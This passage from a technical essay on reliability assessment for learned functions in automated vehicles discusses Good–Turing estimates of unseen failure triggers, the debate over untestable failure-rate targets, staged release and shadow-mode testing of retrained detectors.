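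For conventional software, Littlewood and Strigini later suggested stating the probability that a program contains no faults, which good development practice can support more directly. This is of little use for a learned function, because its developers usually know that it makes errors. Conservative Bayesian inference is still worthwhile because assessors must write down their prior beliefs, which others can then question. But it is a poor reason to shorten the test when those beliefs come only from the assessors' impression of the team.

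### Triggering conditions that nobody has listed

Precursors and near misses help with known dangers, but some dangers are missing from every list because nobody has met them yet. Each can be extremely rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A fleet of 10,000 cars in continuous use would meet a condition that rare about twice a year, and there may be many such conditions.

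ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to show that the risk from unknown scenarios also meets the acceptance criteria. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next event will have a cause that has not occurred before:

P(new) ≈ N₁ / N,

where N is the number of events so far and N₁ the number of causes seen exactly once. Suppose a test fleet has recorded 2,000 detector failures, and engineers have traced each to a triggering condition. If 12 conditions occurred only once, the chance that the next failure has a new trigger is about 12 in 2,000, or 0.6%.

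Exactly 12 of the 2,000 failures have a trigger that appears in none of the others. If we picked one of the 2,000 at random and treated it as the next failure, the chance that its trigger would be new is therefore 12 in 2,000. The next real failure should have about the same chance of a new trigger, provided that it comes from the same traffic and that the failures are independent.

The estimate does not measure severity. Suppose failures with known triggers injure someone in 1 of every 1,000 cases, because engineers have already dealt with the worst ones, while failures with new triggers injure someone in half of cases. New triggers would then cause three times as many injuries as known triggers, even though they account for only 0.6% of failures.

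The formula by Putze and colleagues adds up only the chains of events that someone has identified. To cover the rest, a manufacturer could cautiously assume that every new trigger leads to a death. If the detector fails once in 100 hours, new triggers occur at a rate of 0.006 / 100, or 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is 600 times the EU's indicative limit for deaths, so the assumption is far too pessimistic to prove that the car is safe. The manufacturer would need separate evidence that the car usually copes with detector failures it has not encountered before, for instance because a second sensor makes it brake.

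The result also depends on how finely the engineers divide the conditions. If they count all rain as one trigger, they will soon stop finding new triggers, whereas one as specific as "heavy rain on a red sign at dusk" may well appear only once. They should define the classes before counting. If the test cars never drive in snow, the estimate leaves out everything that happens in snow. As Betschinske and colleagues note, a poor method of collecting data may never cover all scenarios, even with unlimited driving.

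The Good–Turing estimate is therefore most useful for deciding whether to keep exploring. If it stays at 5% from month to month, the fleet is still encountering new kinds of failure and the manufacturer should not extend the release. If it falls to 0.1%, the team will learn little from more driving on the same roads and can send the cars elsewhere.

### Is an unverifiable target worth having?

Engineers have disagreed for decades about whether to set numerical targets that no test can confirm. Littlewood and Strigini think it unreasonable to exempt software from such targets when every other risk in the system is quantified. A limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour is less extreme than it may look, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have a 10% chance of at least one such failure from a single system. The limit depends on how much risk society will tolerate,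 not on whether anyone can test it.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, adds an argument from ALARP, the rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. Developers can hardly judge whether a further measure is worth its cost without estimating the risk it would remove. Ashmore shows that such an estimate is possible in at least one meaningful case but doubts that it is always practical, so standards are unlikely to require it. A developer who only follows the standard may then miss a worthwhile improvement.

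Critics reply that stating a failure rate nobody can check encourages people to believe it. Ladkin (2005) concludes that it would be best to give up claims of ultra-low failure rates that cannot be demonstrated. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect consider the demand for such numbers a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. These practitioners want better development and checking, without having to quantify the result. Similarly, aviation's software guidance omitted error rates for software because no available method could establish them with enough confidence.

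Experience in the nuclear industry gives the critics some support. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand. About 20 years later, the protection system of a proposed British reactor needed 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini complain that validation methods had not improved to match. Writing a smaller number into a requirement is easy, and it can make a safety case look stronger than its evidence.

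The critics' alternative still depends on accident rates, because experts who recommend different development practices have to decide which leads to fewer accidents. Without a number, it is also hard to say what result would prove a safety case wrong. Five deaths in the first million hours would force a manufacturer to withdraw a claim of "less than one death in 10 million hours", but not necessarily a claim of "a rigorous process".

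It seems best to keep the target but state separately what the tests have shown. After a million hours without a death, a manufacturer can claim a fatality rate below 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at 95% confidence. The target of 10⁻⁷ is 30 times lower. The manufacturer then has to justify this factor of 30 in the safety case by other means, such as precursor counts, an independent emergency brake or an analysis of the network's weaknesses, and readers can judge whether the argument is strong enough. Companies already do something close to this. Herd and colleagues describe current safety cases as a mixture of quantitative arguments for selected components and qualitative reasoning for the rest.

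Designers can sometimes avoid relying on failure probabilities too low to test. A British nuclear guideline from the early 1990s did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. If a plant needed a lower probability, it had to have a separate safety mechanism. A similar limit for a learned function would keep every failure budget large enough to test, though the designers would still have to show how often the function and its backup fail together.

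### Staged release

If tests before release cannot show whether hazardous events are rare enough, some of the evidence has to come from use in service. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could start with a less strict requirement if society openly decides to accept the extra risk. Kalra and Paddock likewise call for regulations that can change as evidence accumulates.

In a staged release, the manufacturer begins with a few vehicles in easy conditions and adds more only when their safety record is good enough. Staging the release does not make the vehicles safer. Suppose a fleet has driven a million hours without a death, and nobody has any other evidence about its death rate. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the chance of reaching 30 million hours without a death is 1 in 30, however many stages the manufacturer uses.

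A smaller fleet exposes fewer people while the manufacturer finds out what went wrong. Suppose the true rate is one death per million hours of driving, and it takes a month after the first death to find the cause and stop the cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive an hour a day covers 3 million hours in that month, and three more people die on average. With 1,000 cars, the average is 0.03 deaths. The EU's remaining cap on yearly registrations limits exposure in this way.

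The manufacturer should decide before each stage how many hours it will last, which precursors to count and which results will stop it. Deaths are too rare to guide the early stages, so the decision to expand must rest mainly on injuries, hard braking, missed objects and new triggering conditions. A manufacturer under commercial pressure may be tempted to explain away a bad month, which is a good reason to give the regulator the data and the power to halt the release.

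Retraining makes rare hazardous events even harder to test for, because each new version is a different function. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, and that only long operation without trouble can build confidence in the repair. A manufacturer that retrains a detector every month may never collect enough operating hours on any one version.

In shadow mode, the new version runs alongside the old one, and engineers examine every case in which the two disagree. If the versions disagree in 1 of 10,000 encounters, a million encounters produce 100 cases to check. Engineers can then carry over much of the old version's record, at least for a detector whose outputs can be compared one by one. The comparison cannot reveal errors that both versions make. For an end-to-end driving model, it also cannot show what would have happened if the new version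 had steered differently from the old one.
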